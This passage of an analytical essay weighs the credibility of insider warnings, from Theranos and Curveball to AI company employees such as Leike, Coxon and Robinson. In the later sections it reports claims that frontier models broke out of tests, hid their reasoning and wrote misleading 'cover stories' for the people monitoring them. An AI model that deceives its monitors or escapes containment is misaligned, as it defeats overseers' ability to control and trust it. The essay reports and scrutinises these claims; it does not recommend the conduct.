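It is also uncertain whether Cheung's letter brought the inspectors in. CMS called its visit a "recertification and complaint survey", so part of it was routine. Press scrutiny was also growing. That October, The Wall Street Journal's *Hot Startup Theranos Has Struggled With Its Blood-Test Technology* described a complaint that the company had failed to report results which cast doubt on the Edison's precision. In principle, combining a routine inspection with a complaint investigation gives whistleblowers the sort of cover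 that the theory of retaliation recommends. Theranos still went after both Shultz and Cheung, accusing Shultz of leaking trade secrets and having a lawyer's letter delivered by hand to Cheung at her next job.

Juries later convicted Holmes of defrauding investors and Balwani of defrauding investors and patients. Holmes's jury acquitted her on the patient charges, so the inspection and the company's own retrospective analysis confirm what Cheung and Shultz said better than the verdicts do.

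### Binney, Snowden and the value of a document

The usual lesson drawn from American mass surveillance is that documents determine whether insiders are believed. William Binney, a mathematician and former technical director at the National Security Agency (NSA) with more than thirty years' experience, complained through official channels from 2002 without result. Edward Snowden, a 29-year-old contractor, gave journalists a large collection of secret files in 2013 and was widely believed within days.

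The two cases are much harder to compare than they seem, partly because the two men made different claims. In September 2002, Binney, his colleagues Kirk Wiebe and Edward Loomis, and the congressional staff member Diane Roark sent the Pentagon's inspector general a complaint that was chiefly about waste. They said the NSA was spending heavily on a data-analysis system called Trailblazer when it had a cheaper and better one, ThinThread. The complaint persuaded the inspector general, whose audit, finished in December 2004, largely supported it, and the NSA later abandoned Trailblazer. But the public saw only a heavily censored version of the audit, in 2011, and by then the FBI had searched the complainants' homes. Binney made his public charge that the agency was collecting Americans' communications in bulk mostly in 2011 and 2012, without documents to support it.

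Two newspaper reports that made nearly the same claim allow a closer comparison. In May 2006 USA Today reported, from unnamed sources, that the NSA was collecting the call records of tens of millions of Americans from telephone companies. Verizon and BellSouth denied having a contract to supply them, the government would not confirm the story, and the paper soon conceded that it could not establish that the two companies were involved. On 5 June 2013 the Guardian published a secret court order from Snowden's files that required a Verizon subsidiary to hand over all its call records daily. With the document public, the denials stopped, and the director of national intelligence acknowledged the programme the next day.

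Even these two cases differ in more than the document. They were seven years apart, and in March 2013 the same director had told a Senate hearing that the NSA did not wittingly collect data on millions of Americans, so the order revealed the programme and also showed that his testimony was false. The journalists working with Snowden also released the files one story at a time, which kept the subject in the news and made it risky for officials to deny anything.

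Two other episodes suggest that a document is neither necessary nor enough. In December 2005 the New York Times, citing unnamed officials, revealed that the NSA was listening to some international calls without warrants. President George W. Bush confirmed it the next day. In 2006 Mark Klein, a retired AT&T technician, came forward with company documents about a room in San Francisco where equipment copied internet traffic. The documents were genuine, but they described only the wiring, so readers had to infer what the NSA did with the copy. In 2008 Congress gave the telephone companies immunity from the lawsuits that followed. By contrast, readers of the Verizon order could see in plain words what the company had to hand over and to whom.

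Genuine documents can mislead too. One of Snowden's slides described collection "directly from the servers" of Google, Facebook and other firms, and journalists at first took this to mean that the NSA could access those servers whenever it wanted. The firms denied this, and the programme turned out to work by sending them legal demands for particular accounts instead.

Snowden was right on the central point. In 2014 the government's own privacy oversight board found that the telephone programme lacked a viable legal basis, and in 2015 a federal appeals court held that Congress had never authorised it. Documents probably sped up belief a great deal, but this pair of cases cannot separate their effect from the effects of timing, skilled journalists and an official caught in a false statement.

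### Two defectors from the Soviet germ-weapons programme

In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a research institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain during a business trip to France. He said that the Soviet Union was running a biological weapons programme behind a civilian pharmaceutical organisation called Biopreparat, and that the programme included work on antibiotic-resistant plague. The Soviet Union had signed a treaty in 1972 that banned all such weapons. Pasechnik's evidence was mainly his own testimony, and the programme he described was far larger than Western analysts had thought likely.

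There were decent reasons to doubt him. He was a single source. Scientists had argued for a decade over a deadly anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk in 1979, which Moscow blamed on tainted meat, and some eminent Western biologists found that explanation plausible. Fermenters and freeze-dryers can make vaccines as well as weapons. London and Washington also had a political interest in the answer, because they were negotiating arms reductions with Mikhail Gorbachev and did not want to weaken him by announcing that his government was breaking a treaty.

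British specialists came to believe Pasechnik within months, and in May 1990 the American and British ambassadors raised the matter privately with the Soviet government. In January 1991 a joint team visited four Biopreparat sites. At Obolensk, near Moscow, the visitors saw chambers that looked built for testing germs spread by explosives. At Koltsovo in Siberia, a scientist let slip that the laboratory worked with smallpox, which it was not supposed to have. Their hosts had cleaned up the sites beforehand and insisted that all the work was for defence. Most of the inspectors left convinced that Pasechnik had told the truth, but their evidence was suspicious equipment and evasive answers. An inspection like this can make a claim much more likely without proving it, particularly when the inspected party chooses what to show.

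Ken Alibek, the first deputy head of Biopreparat, was one of the officials who had organised the concealment. In December 1991 he went with a Soviet team on the return visit to the United States, expecting to find an American programme, and saw only derelict buildings. He left for America in 1992. Alibek outranked Pasechnik and had seen parts of the system that Pasechnik hadn't, so his account was real corroboration. But both men had worked for the same organisation and would have heard some of the same rumours.

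By the time he arrived, few people still disputed that the programme existed. Boris Yeltsin, the new Russian president, had acknowledged it in early 1992, a little over two years after Pasechnik's defection, and in May he said that the military had caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak. Two years later a team led by Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had earlier thought the meat story plausible, published a map showing that nearly all the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of a military compound. Papers kept by Vitaly Katayev, a Communist Party official, have since shown that Soviet leaders discussed the programme and what to do about the defection.

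Much of the detail remains unconfirmed. Alibek said that the Soviet Union had stockpiled smallpox by the ton and that its scientists had tried to combine viruses into new weapons. Other specialists doubted some of this, and Russia has never opened its military laboratories to foreign inspectors. Proof that the programme existed did not confirm everything he said about it, though his listeners could understandably forget this because the claim that had sounded wildest in 1989 turned out to be true.

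### Curveball, who was believed

In 1999 an Iraqi chemical engineer sought asylum in Germany. He told German intelligence that he had helped build mobile laboratories that made biological weapons for Saddam Hussein, and that he had been present at an accident in 1998 that killed twelve technicians. The Germans passed his statements to the US Defense Intelligence Agency, which gave him the code name Curveball and circulated almost 100 reports from him. Iraq had no such laboratories, but in October 2002 the American intelligence agencies stated with high confidence that it did. Colin Powell, the Secretary of State, described them to the United Nations Security Council on 5 February 2003, six weeks before the invasion.

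The commission on intelligence failures headed by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb, which reported to President Bush in March 2005, examined why so many experts had believed Curveball. They did so largely because he had qualities that usually count in an insider's favour. He was technically trained and claimed first-hand knowledge. He named sites and described equipment in great detail, and analysts judged the details feasible. But detail is evidence of honesty only when a liar would expect someone to check it. The Germans kept American officers away from him, saying that he would refuse to speak to Americans, and for most of the period nobody could go to Iraq to check his claims. The one American official who met him before the war came away worried that he had a drinking problem.

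His story also matched what the analysts already thought. Iraq had hidden a biological weapons programme from inspectors until 1995, so they had reason to suspect another. But they mistakenly trusted Curveball more because he confirmed their suspicion. Suppose an analyst is 75% sure that the weapons exist, and Curveball's report deserves a likelihood ratio of 3. She should then be 90% sure. If she decides that he must be a good source because he confirms what she suspected, and raises the ratio to 9, she will be 96% sure. The extra six points come entirely from counting her earlier opinion twice.

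Three other sources seemed to corroborate the mobile laboratories, but their support was weak. The Defense Intelligence Agency had labelled one of them a fabricator in May 2002, yet his claims kept circulating and appeared in Powell's speech. Another recanted after the war. At one of the sites Curveball described, a wall blocked the path that trailers would have needed, but analysts attributed it to Iraqi deception. Because they treated the absence of evidence as a sign of concealment, no observation could lower their estimate that the laboratories existed.

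Some people inside the CIA had doubts about Curveball. Late in 2002 a German official warned one of the agency's division chiefs that he might be unstable and might have made the story up. The night before Powell spoke, the American who had met Curveball put his concerns in an email. A superior replied that the war would happen whatever Curveball had or hadn't said, and that the people in charge probably weren't very interested in whether he knew what he was talking about. None of these reasons for distrusting Curveball's warning reached Powell, much as the warning at NASA had got lost on its way up.

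Once investigators could visit Iraq freely, they quickly learned from records and former colleagues that Curveball had lost his job at the plant in 1995 and had not been where he said he was in 1998. The CIA withdrew his reports in May 2004, more than four years after the first of them. In 2011 he told the Guardian that he had invented the laboratories to help bring down Saddam Hussein.

### Comparing the cases

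Seniority, claims of first-hand knowledge and vivid technical detail don't separate the true warnings from the false one. Cheung was right, though she was in her first job. Curveball, who was lying, claimed first-hand knowledge as firmly as anyone and gave technical detail at least as vivid as Boisjoly's. An official who ranked all these people by how convincing they sounded might well have put him near the top.

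Insider warnings were judged more accurately when someone checked them. What the Theranos inspectors and the visitors to Biopreparat saw supported the insiders, and the government confirmed the Verizon order. Nobody tested a full joint at 29°F before the Challenger flew, though waiting a few hours would have made the test unnecessary. Nobody with authority over the American estimate verified that Curveball had been where he said he was. Even an inspection can miss evidence, since a host can clean a laboratory before the visitors arrive.

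In all five cases, the receivers' hopes about the warning turned out to be wrong. NASA's booster managers, the Theranos leadership, the NSA and two governments courting Gorbachev all had reasons to hope the insider was mistaken, but the insider was right. Washington in 2002 was looking for evidence against Iraq and got it from Curveball, who was making it up. His reports met fewer obstacles in three years than Boisjoly's photographs did in half an hour. The practical precaution is to check a welcome warning at least as hard as an unwelcome one.

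Five cases can suggest causes like these but can't prove them. They were chosen because they are famous and well documented, so they have the same selection bias as the whistleblower lists, and the fact that four of the five warnings were true doesn't show how often insiders are right. Adding Jeffrey Wigand, who exposed a tobacco company, or Frances Haugen, who exposed Facebook, would only add more vindicated insiders. The causes are also hard to separate because the cases differ in several ways at once. Snowden differed from Binney in evidence, timing and publicity, and Curveball differed from Pasechnik in honesty as well as in how eagerly people received him.

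A fairer test would examine all decisions where someone objected, not only those that led to scandals. NASA and its contractors must have dealt with many last-minute objections over 24 shuttle flights, most of them now forgotten because the flight went well. Researchers could collect these objections and use the engineering records to work out which were sound. They could then see whether bad charts, a shifted burden of proof or an impatient customer made a sound objection more likely to be rejected.

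| Case | Claim | Evidence shown | Insider's position | Receiver's interest | Time until belief | Was it true? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Challenger, 1986 | Cold could stop the booster seals from working | Charts, photographs and bench tests, with ring temperatures for only two flights | Engineers at the contractor | NASA had a schedule; Thiokol had a major customer | Thiokol's managers accepted it at once and dropped it within about two hours | Yes |
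| Theranos, 2014–16 | The machines gave unreliable results | Failed quality checks that an inspector could look up | Two junior laboratory staff | Management depended on the product; the regulator did not | 21 months from Shultz's email, 4 from Cheung's letter to CMS | Yes on the main point; CMS made no finding on some allegations |
| Binney and colleagues, from 2002 | The NSA was wasting money; later, that it was collecting Americans' data in bulk | Inside knowledge of both systems; no public documents on surveillance | Senior technical staff, recently retired | The NSA was defending a large project and a secret programme | About 2 years for waste; for surveillance, not widely until 2013 | Largely |
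| Snowden, 2013 | The NSA was collecting call records and other data in bulk | Thousands of secret files, including a court order | Contractor | The government was defending the programme and its past denials | About a day for the call records | Yes on the main point; journalists misread one slide |
| Pasechnik and Alibek, 1989 and 1992 | The Soviet Union had a vast illegal germ-weapons programme | Testimony, then a partial inspection | Institute director; first deputy head of Biopreparat | Britain and America wanted good relations with Gorbachev | Months for British specialists; over 2 years until Russia admitted it | Yes, though some of Alibek's details remain unconfirmed |
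| Curveball, 1999–2004 | Iraq made biological weapons in mobile laboratories | Detailed testimony that American officials could not test | Chemical engineer seeking asylum | Washington wanted evidence against Iraq | Analysts accepted it from 2000; the CIA withdrew it in 2004 | No |

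## Warnings from AI company employees, 2022 to 2026

Inquiries and court cases eventually established who had been right about the rocket seals and the blood tests. No inquiry has yet examined the AI companies' files, so most people who heard the warnings in this table had little evidence beyond the employees' word.

| Who and when | Role | Kind of claim | Evidence attached | Personal cost | Support from colleagues | Response |
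|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blake Lemoine, June 2022 | Google engineer who tested a chatbot | Capability: the chatbot was sentient | Edited transcripts | Google suspended him, then fired him | None in public | Google and most experts rejected the claim |
| Geoffrey Hinton, May 2023 | Senior researcher at Google | Forecast | None | Little; he was 75 | Many leading researchers | Worldwide coverage |
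| Unnamed OpenAI researchers, November 2023 | Research staff | Capability | A letter that reporters had not seen | Unknown | Most staff sided with the chief executive | A source denied that the board had received it |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, April 2024 | Governance researcher at OpenAI | Forecast of how OpenAI would behave | His exit contract | Risked about $2 million | Other former staff | OpenAI backed down over the contract |
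| Jan Leike, May 2024 | Co-head of an OpenAI safety team | Safeguard | None, but a complaint that records could test | His job, soon replaced | Other safety staff left too | 6.1 million views; OpenAI dissolved the team |
| Mrinank Sharma, February 2026 | Head of an Anthropic safeguards team | Forecast, loosely stated | None | His job | Nothing prominent | About 1 million views |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | More than 1,100 AI company staff | Forecast | None | None apparent | Executives signed too | Wide coverage |
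| Jacob Coxon, September 2026 | Researcher at Anthropic, earlier at OpenAI | Mostly forecast | None | Unvested Anthropic shares | Three serving Anthropic researchers | Over 100 million views; senators of both parties |
| David Robinson, October 2026 | Led the writing of OpenAI's launch safety reports | Safeguard | Public incidents | His job | An outside researcher vouched for him | OpenAI said it keeps improving |
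| Unnamed staff, November 2026 | Sources at or close to Anthropic and OpenAI | All three | None published | None unless someone identifies them | More than two dozen sources | Democrats called for oversight |

### Early warnings at Google and OpenAI

Blake Lemoine published more raw material than anyone else in the table but persuaded very few people. At Google, he tested LaMDA, a conversational language model, for hateful output and came to think it was sentient. In June 2022 he released long transcripts in which LaMDA produced sentences about its feelings and its fear of death. The public had to decide whether to believe an employee about a system it could not use, although he was not exactly warning of a danger.

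Lemoine's transcripts were real, although he had joined several sessions together and edited his own questions. But they were weak evidence that LaMDA had feelings. It had learned to continue text written by people, who often write about their feelings, so it would have produced much the same words without having any. When a Washington Post reporter asked LaMDA whether it thought of itself as a person, it answered no. Lemoine said it was giving her the answer she wanted, but by that reasoning it could have been doing the same for him.

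Google replied that hundreds of its researchers and engineers had talked with LaMDA and that it knew of nobody else who made such claims. The company had an interest in saying so, but if it was right, almost nobody with the same access agreed with him.

Geoffrey Hinton's warning relied on his reputation as one of the founders of the field, not on transcripts. He left Google in May 2023 so that he could speak freely, and he puts the odds of an AI catastrophe at 10% to 20%, as Lichtenberg recounts. He also said that Google had acted responsibly, so he was making a forecast rather than accusing his employer. At 75, he risked little by speaking, but he was warning people about his own life's work, which probably made him more persuasive.

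On 22 November 2023, five days after OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, Reuters reported that several researchers had written to warn the board about a discovery they thought could threaten humanity. The reporters had not seen the letter. The discovery was reportedly a model called Q* that could solve school-level mathematics problems. A source then told The Verge that the board had never received such a letter, and OpenAI announced in 2024 that a law firm's review had found that safety concerns did not lead to the dismissal. According to Tech Brew, the review never produced a written report, so outsiders can't check its finding either.

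Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* reports that the vast majority of staff threatened to quit if Altman did not return, and he was back within five days. Employees may have thought the board's fears were foolish, if they knew of any. They may also have been loyal to Altman, or worried about a large pending sale of employee shares. The number of colleagues who take a side is little help in judging a warning unless the listener knows why they took that side.

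### Leike, Kokotajlo and the July letter

Jan Leike led OpenAI's alignment work until he resigned in May 2024, complaining that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). His most useful remark, in a thread that Lawfare quotes, was the narrower complaint that his team had been "struggling for compute", the computing power it needed for its research.

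OpenAI had publicly promised that team a fifth of its computing power in 2023, so anyone with the allocation records could have checked Leike's complaint immediately. Later reporting supports him. According to Tech Brew, The New Yorker found that the team got only about 1% to 2%, at most a tenth of the promised share, and on the oldest hardware. If that figure came from members of Leike's own team, though, it partly repeats his complaint. Leike also soon joined Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, so he gave up less than someone who leaves the industry. His new job and its smaller sacrifice are reasons to discount his complaint, but they matter little if the 1% to 2% figure is right.

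Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked at OpenAI from 2022 to April 2024 (Fortune, 2024), took a much larger risk. He had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly as it approached human-level AI, and he refused to sign an exit agreement that would have stopped him from criticising it. *What Happens When AI Insiders Speak Up?*, a collection of cases from the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), puts the shares he stood to lose at about $2 million, or 85% of his family's net worth.

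OpenAI eventually said it would not cancel anyone's vested shares, giving way on the part of his story that reporters could check by reading a contract. He had left because of his forecast of how the company would behave, which nobody could check.

In his letter of February 2026, Mrinank Sharma wrote that it is hard to let values govern actions, at work and elsewhere, but he gave no example of Anthropic failing to do so. The letter cited no contracts or numbers. People reposted it about 5,000 times in two days.

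*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter signed by 1,171 AI company employees, appeared on 28 July. Willison (2026) found 1,324 signatures a few days later. The letter said that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then become too fast for anyone to understand or control the results. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI development. It did not ask any company to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said many of the signatories he had talked to did not want a pause (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

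Anthropic's chief executive signed the letter, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division. An employee who signs what the boss has signed takes little risk, so the signature is weak evidence that the employee feels strongly. The executives' signatures are better evidence that the fear isn't confined to a few junior researchers. Tyler Johnston, who runs a watchdog group called the Midas Project, told Nolan that agreement among bitter rivals was a reason to pay attention. He is partly right, but each company would also benefit from a slowdown that bound the others, so they had reasons to agree besides worry.

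The number of signatures is also hard to interpret without knowing how many people could have signed. If 15,000 could have at the start, about 8% did. The rest may have disagreed, feared trouble, or never opened the email.

### What Coxon claimed and who backed him

Jacob Coxon posted on 8 September 2026. He had spent three years working on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from huge amounts of text, first at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* attributes his resignation to fear of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves with little human help.

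Readers tended to conflate several claims in his post. He wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and he clearly thought they were right. He also wrote of his two former employers, "Neither company is acting responsibly." He said OpenAI's staff had not grasped the stakes, while Anthropic's understood them but were "locked in a race to get there first" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*).

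Colleagues confirmed the claim about employees' beliefs the same evening, in replies quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*. Evan Hubinger wrote that "Jacob is correct here", and Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team, added that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Joe Benton, also a safety researcher there, called the account "broadly accurate". All three know first-hand what people at Anthropic say to each other, so their replies corroborate this claim, though an anonymous staff survey would be stronger evidence.

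They gave the accusation less support. Hubinger wrote that he believed Anthropic "is trying its best", which is hard to reconcile with Coxon's charge of irresponsibility. Coxon told Axios that he had not seen the company compromise safety, and neither he nor Hubinger pointed to a rule that Anthropic had broken.

The most informative statement of the episode may be Hubinger's, that Anthropic does not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and is not clearly on track to get one. This is close to a safeguard claim, and Hubinger's own job is to work on the problem. The statement is more credible because it reflected badly on him and on his employer, which was about to sell shares to the public.

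Coxon's sacrifice was also fairly good evidence that he thought the matter urgent. Anthropic's employees must stay six months before any shares vest, he told Axios, and he left after four. If he had waited until November, he could have received his first shares at about the time the company went public, and then posted the same words. Someone who saw no urgency would probably have waited.

The OpenAI shares he kept are harder to interpret. He stood to lose money if warnings like his scare investors or bring on regulation, but to gain if they inflate the value of AI companies, as the marketing theory holds. A listener would have to know which effect such warnings have before holding the shares against him.

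### How politicians responded

Politicians reacted faster than they had to earlier warnings from AI staff. Within about two days, Republican senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell". A former British Treasury minister wanted a multinational treaty on superintelligence, and a Labour MP proposed a ban on developing "out-of-control" models, according to Lichtenberg. The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) reports that by 12 September three senators from opposite ends of the AI debate were supporting the same bill. New York City Council speaker Julie Menin then asked Coxon to testify in October while the council considered a package of AI bills. The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026) adds that representatives of some of the biggest AI companies were also due to appear at the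 hearing.

Not all of this shows that Coxon changed anyone's mind. Senator Bernie Sanders had called for AI regulation well before September. He welcomed the post as an admission by "the very people building this technology" (Huamani, 2026, *‘Gambling with our lives’*), and he would surely have agreed with Coxon whatever evidence it contained. Cruz's alarm is more interesting because it was less predictable, given that he had pushed for a moratorium on state AI laws in 2025. But calling something scary did not commit him to voting any particular way.

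### Why his post travelled so far

Coxon's view count rose from 100 million to more than 150 million by 10 September, according to Forlini (2026) in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*. That is about 25 times Leike's total and 150 times Sharma's. Coxon had nearly every advantage that anyone has suggested to explain the difference.

| | Leike, May 2024 | Sharma, February 2026 | Coxon, September 2026 |
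|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | His job, soon replaced by one at Anthropic | His job | His job and unvested shares |
| Colleagues | Other safety staff resigned | Nothing comparable | Three serving researchers agreed in public |
| Timing | Before the backlash against data centres | As the backlash began | After months of it |
| Recent incidents | None comparable | None comparable | Models from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken out of tests |

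Three posts can't show which of these advantages mattered, but other details help with some of them.

His financial sacrifice is the easiest factor to rule out as the main reason the post drew so much attention. The post already had more than 115 million views when Axios broke the news about the shares, so most of that audience had not heard what he gave up. Kokotajlo had risked a fortune two years earlier and drew far less attention.

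Colleagues' support looks like a more promising explanation. Forlini thinks Hubinger's quick reply emphasized how serious the post was. But the attention to the post may also have prompted the reply, since people are more likely to answer a post that everyone they know is already reading. And the July letter drew no comparable political reaction, though it had more than a thousand supporters, several of them famous in the field.

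The letter's reception is also hard to explain by timing or recent incidents. By late July public opinion had already turned against data centres, and OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face hack only a week earlier. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the breach rattled even Altman, who said it was the first he had felt "viscerally". If a receptive public and a frightening incident were enough, the letter should have gained wide attention too.

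But the letter was a careful request to a government about "technical and governance tools", while Coxon wrote that everyone might die. Lichtenberg calls Leike's post "nearly identical" to Coxon's, but the words he quotes from it are about safety culture at one company, a narrower and less dramatic subject than extinction. The wording may explain as much of the gap as anything in the table. Coxon also gave several interviews the day he posted.

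Luck is another possible explanation. Posts spread when people with large followings happen to share them early, and a few get far more attention than the rest. Suppose the number of posts that reach a given view count halves each time that count doubles. Then one in a hundred of the posts that reached a million views, as Sharma's did, would go on to reach 100 million, and with ten such posts there would be about a 10% chance that at least one did. Pure luck is therefore an unlikely explanation, but it can't be ruled out. If the change in the public mood had multiplied every such post's audience by ten, luck would need to account for only another factor of ten, which would happen for one post in ten.

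The effects of timing, incidents, wording, colleagues' support and luck therefore remain hard to separate. X could separate some of them using its hourly view counts for the post. A jump in views just after Hubinger replied would point to colleagues' support. If views were already rising quickly before he replied, his reply was probably more a result of the attention than a cause of it.

### What the sceptics said

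Forlini objected mainly that Coxon offered no proof. He shared no emails or screenshots, named no project that somebody could stop, and described no occasion when managers ignored a danger. She quotes the journalist Taylor Lorenz, who accused him of "vagueposting", and Ian Krietzberg of Puck News, who said Coxon was not blowing the whistle on either company because he revealed no private information about them. Even Axios, which urged readers to take the warnings seriously, conceded that they were "impossible to validate or appraise".

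This objection holds for the claims about the danger, and mostly for the claims about the companies' conduct. It's weaker against the claim about what AI researchers believe, since Hubinger and Marks confirmed it under their own names. Their confirmation gave anyone who had followed the subject little reason to change their mind, because executives had been signing statements about extinction since 2023. But readers who had assumed that the people building AI thought it was safe learned that many of them do not.

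Coxon's vagueness can also be defended. Publishing documents could have exposed him to a lawsuit, and a post without them may make it easier for others who also lack proof to speak. Forlini suggests the second point herself and gives him credit for giving up the shares, but she still thinks a more specific post might already have led to change.

The colleagues' agreement would count for less if they all had the same reasons for it. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, the computer scientist Cal Newport guesses that these companies build such risky systems because of a shared ideology in which superintelligent AI will either heal the world or destroy it. He wasn't discussing how much the replies to Coxon prove, but if his guess is right, the three colleagues' agreement adds little to Coxon's own statement. All three also work on safety, a field that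 attracts people who were already worried. Marks's remark about senior staff could reflect either evidence or shared ideology, because senior people have seen more of the evidence and have also spent longer among colleagues who think this way.

Two facts are evidence that these fears are not just a local delusion. Coxon worked on making models more capable, and people expect less alarm from employees who do that work than from safety teams. Similar fears also exist outside the companies. Nolan cites a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers in which the typical respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause extinction or something similarly bad, and 10% when the question was about losing control of advanced systems. That is close to Hubinger's figure. But those researchers had read many of the same arguments, and none had watched an AI system cause a catastrophe, so the survey is better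 evidence that the belief is common than that it is true.

Newport thinks the alarm is too general. He says the real hazard is one narrow kind of system, a program that keeps asking a language model what to do next and carries out the answers. Such a program runs for days at a time with hacking tools, few safety checks and nobody watching. He notes that OpenAI scanned tens of millions of records from ordinary coding agents and found no serious incident. He proposes that companies stop building the dangerous kind, which he says would have essentially no effect on revenue, though he gives no figures. He is also guessing at what Hubinger had in mind. Hubinger's post was about superintelligence, which Newport doubts such programs can ever become.

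Axios responded to critics who took the warnings for advertising by saying that its reporters had been talking for months to dozens of people inside the companies, and that those people sounded increasingly frightened. Private fear is harder to explain as marketing than a public statement, though people who talk to reporters usually expect their words to be published in some form. Coxon replied that he no longer had anything to gain by "juicing up Anthropic's valuation", which is true but doesn't rule out interests outside Anthropic.

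Forlini also complained about the lack of a remedy. Coxon urged fellow researchers to call for different conditions, but had no advice for her friend, an arts reporter who wanted to know how to respond to the apocalypse. That is no reason to think the warning is false, because people can notice a problem without knowing how to fix it. Fewer people noticed the July letter, which did propose a remedy.

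### Robinson and the staff without names

David Robinson's essay in The Atlantic on 3 October met some of these objections. He had worked at OpenAI for three and a half years, and The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) credits him with the safety reports for 12 launches. He criticized OpenAI's method, writing that the company "has thrived by trial and error" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'*, 2026). He argued that looking for problems and then improving the guardrails guarantees periodic failures, and that these failures are getting bigger as systems become more capable. As a remedy, he proposed the kind of care that nuclear plants take, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026).

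Readers can follow much of Robinson's argument without trusting him, because OpenAI itself describes its approach as "iterative deployment" and the Hugging Face breach is public knowledge. They depend more on his word for the claim that the rush from launch to launch left too little room for care. He was well placed to know, and he was partly criticising his own work, since he had helped to present those launches to the public. The internal schedules would be better evidence. OpenAI answered that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices, without confirming or denying anything about the schedules.

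J. Nathan Matias, a researcher who knows Robinson, called him one of the most principled and pragmatic people he knows, and wrote that the day Robinson decides a problem can't be solved from inside is a day to take action (Matias, 2026). Praise from a friend should carry somewhat less weight, but a reference like this is about the insider's judgement, which forfeited pay can't establish.

*OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology site 爱范儿, collects some harsher comments from other readers. One proposed that anyone who leaves an AI company on grounds of conscience must disclose how many shares they own and how many they have sold. That seems a good rule. Someone who has already sold their shares loses less by speaking out, so their departure is a weaker signal than Coxon's, but they also have less to gain from hype.

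The day before Robinson's essay, The Wall Street Journal reported that three safety researchers had left OpenAI. The company said it had dismissed them for mishandling sensitive information. Joshua Achiam, its chief futurist until July, objected that OpenAI had not said enough about what kind of information it was, which he considered crucial. He was right that knowing this would help outsiders tell retaliation from ordinary discipline. No reported evidence connects the dismissals with Robinson's departure. Even so, they gave any colleague who was thinking of showing a document to an outsider a reason to reconsider, or to do it anonymously.

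Many insiders had already chosen to stay anonymous. AIWI counted 16 cases between March 2025 and February 2026 in which insiders raised concerns anonymously through journalists, compared with six cases with named whistleblowers. Six of the anonymous cases involved OpenAI and five involved xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. In one of the OpenAI cases, the company's security team had reportedly built a version of ChatGPT that compared news stories based on leaks with internal messages and documents to find out which employees had access to the leaked information.

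AIWI concludes that anonymous reporting now far outpaces public disclosure, but its numbers aren't quite enough to show that. It picked 22 cases from the more than 70 it reviewed. The named cases go back years and include people from Facebook and Tesla, but they leave out Sharma's resignation, which falls inside the twelve months. AIWI also did not ask the companies for their side.

The anonymous cases show that unnamed sources can make specific claims. In April 2025 insiders said that OpenAI had cut safety tests of its main models from months to days, and had run some tests on earlier versions than the ones it released. Test records could settle both of these safeguard claims. That August a 200-page internal Meta document became public, so people could read the evidence without having to judge the person who leaked it. The document allowed chatbots to hold romantic conversations with minors.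 Afterwards 44 state attorneys general wrote to AI companies, and the Senate opened an investigation.

The staff who spoke to Axios for its report of 24 November 2026 published nothing like that. Mills cites more than two dozen sources, who said that the unreleased models were hard to contain and that the most advanced ones had hidden their reasoning or written a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them. Several employees thought that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were.

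Mills describes the two dozen as people familiar with the internal debates, some of them outside the companies. She doesn't say how many ran a test in which a model got out of control. Some may also be among the dozens of insiders Axios mentioned in September, so adding the two figures could count the same people twice.

The companies' replies may be the best evidence in the article. OpenAI's spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the hardest safety work was still ahead. The spokesperson also said Anthropic had delayed pretraining a recent model to improve security. Neither spokesperson denied that the models were hard to contain. A company with good test results would have had strong reason to mention them, although lawyers sometimes prefer that a company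 say as little as possible.

The reaction came mostly from Democrats. Raw Story's *Horror spreads as AI staffers secretly terrified* (2026) quotes some of them, including Senator Brian Schatz, who called it indefensible to put the matter off until next year. Representative Greg Casar wanted the public to hear directly from the employees. A hearing would at least let members of Congress ask each employee what they saw themselves and what they heard from someone else, which the article doesn't make clear.

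## AI capability claims that outsiders could check

An AI company that warns about its own model can let outsiders test the model, which an employee posting on X usually can't do. Companies have issued such warnings since 2019, and outsiders have checked parts of several.

### GPT-2, withheld for nine months

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that continued any text a user gave it. The company published samples, a paper and a small version. It withheld the full model, which had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns), because it feared people would use it for fake news, spam and abuse. Newspapers reported that OpenAI had built an AI too dangerous to release. Many researchers suspected a publicity stunt, and some complained that they couldn't test OpenAI's claim without the full model.

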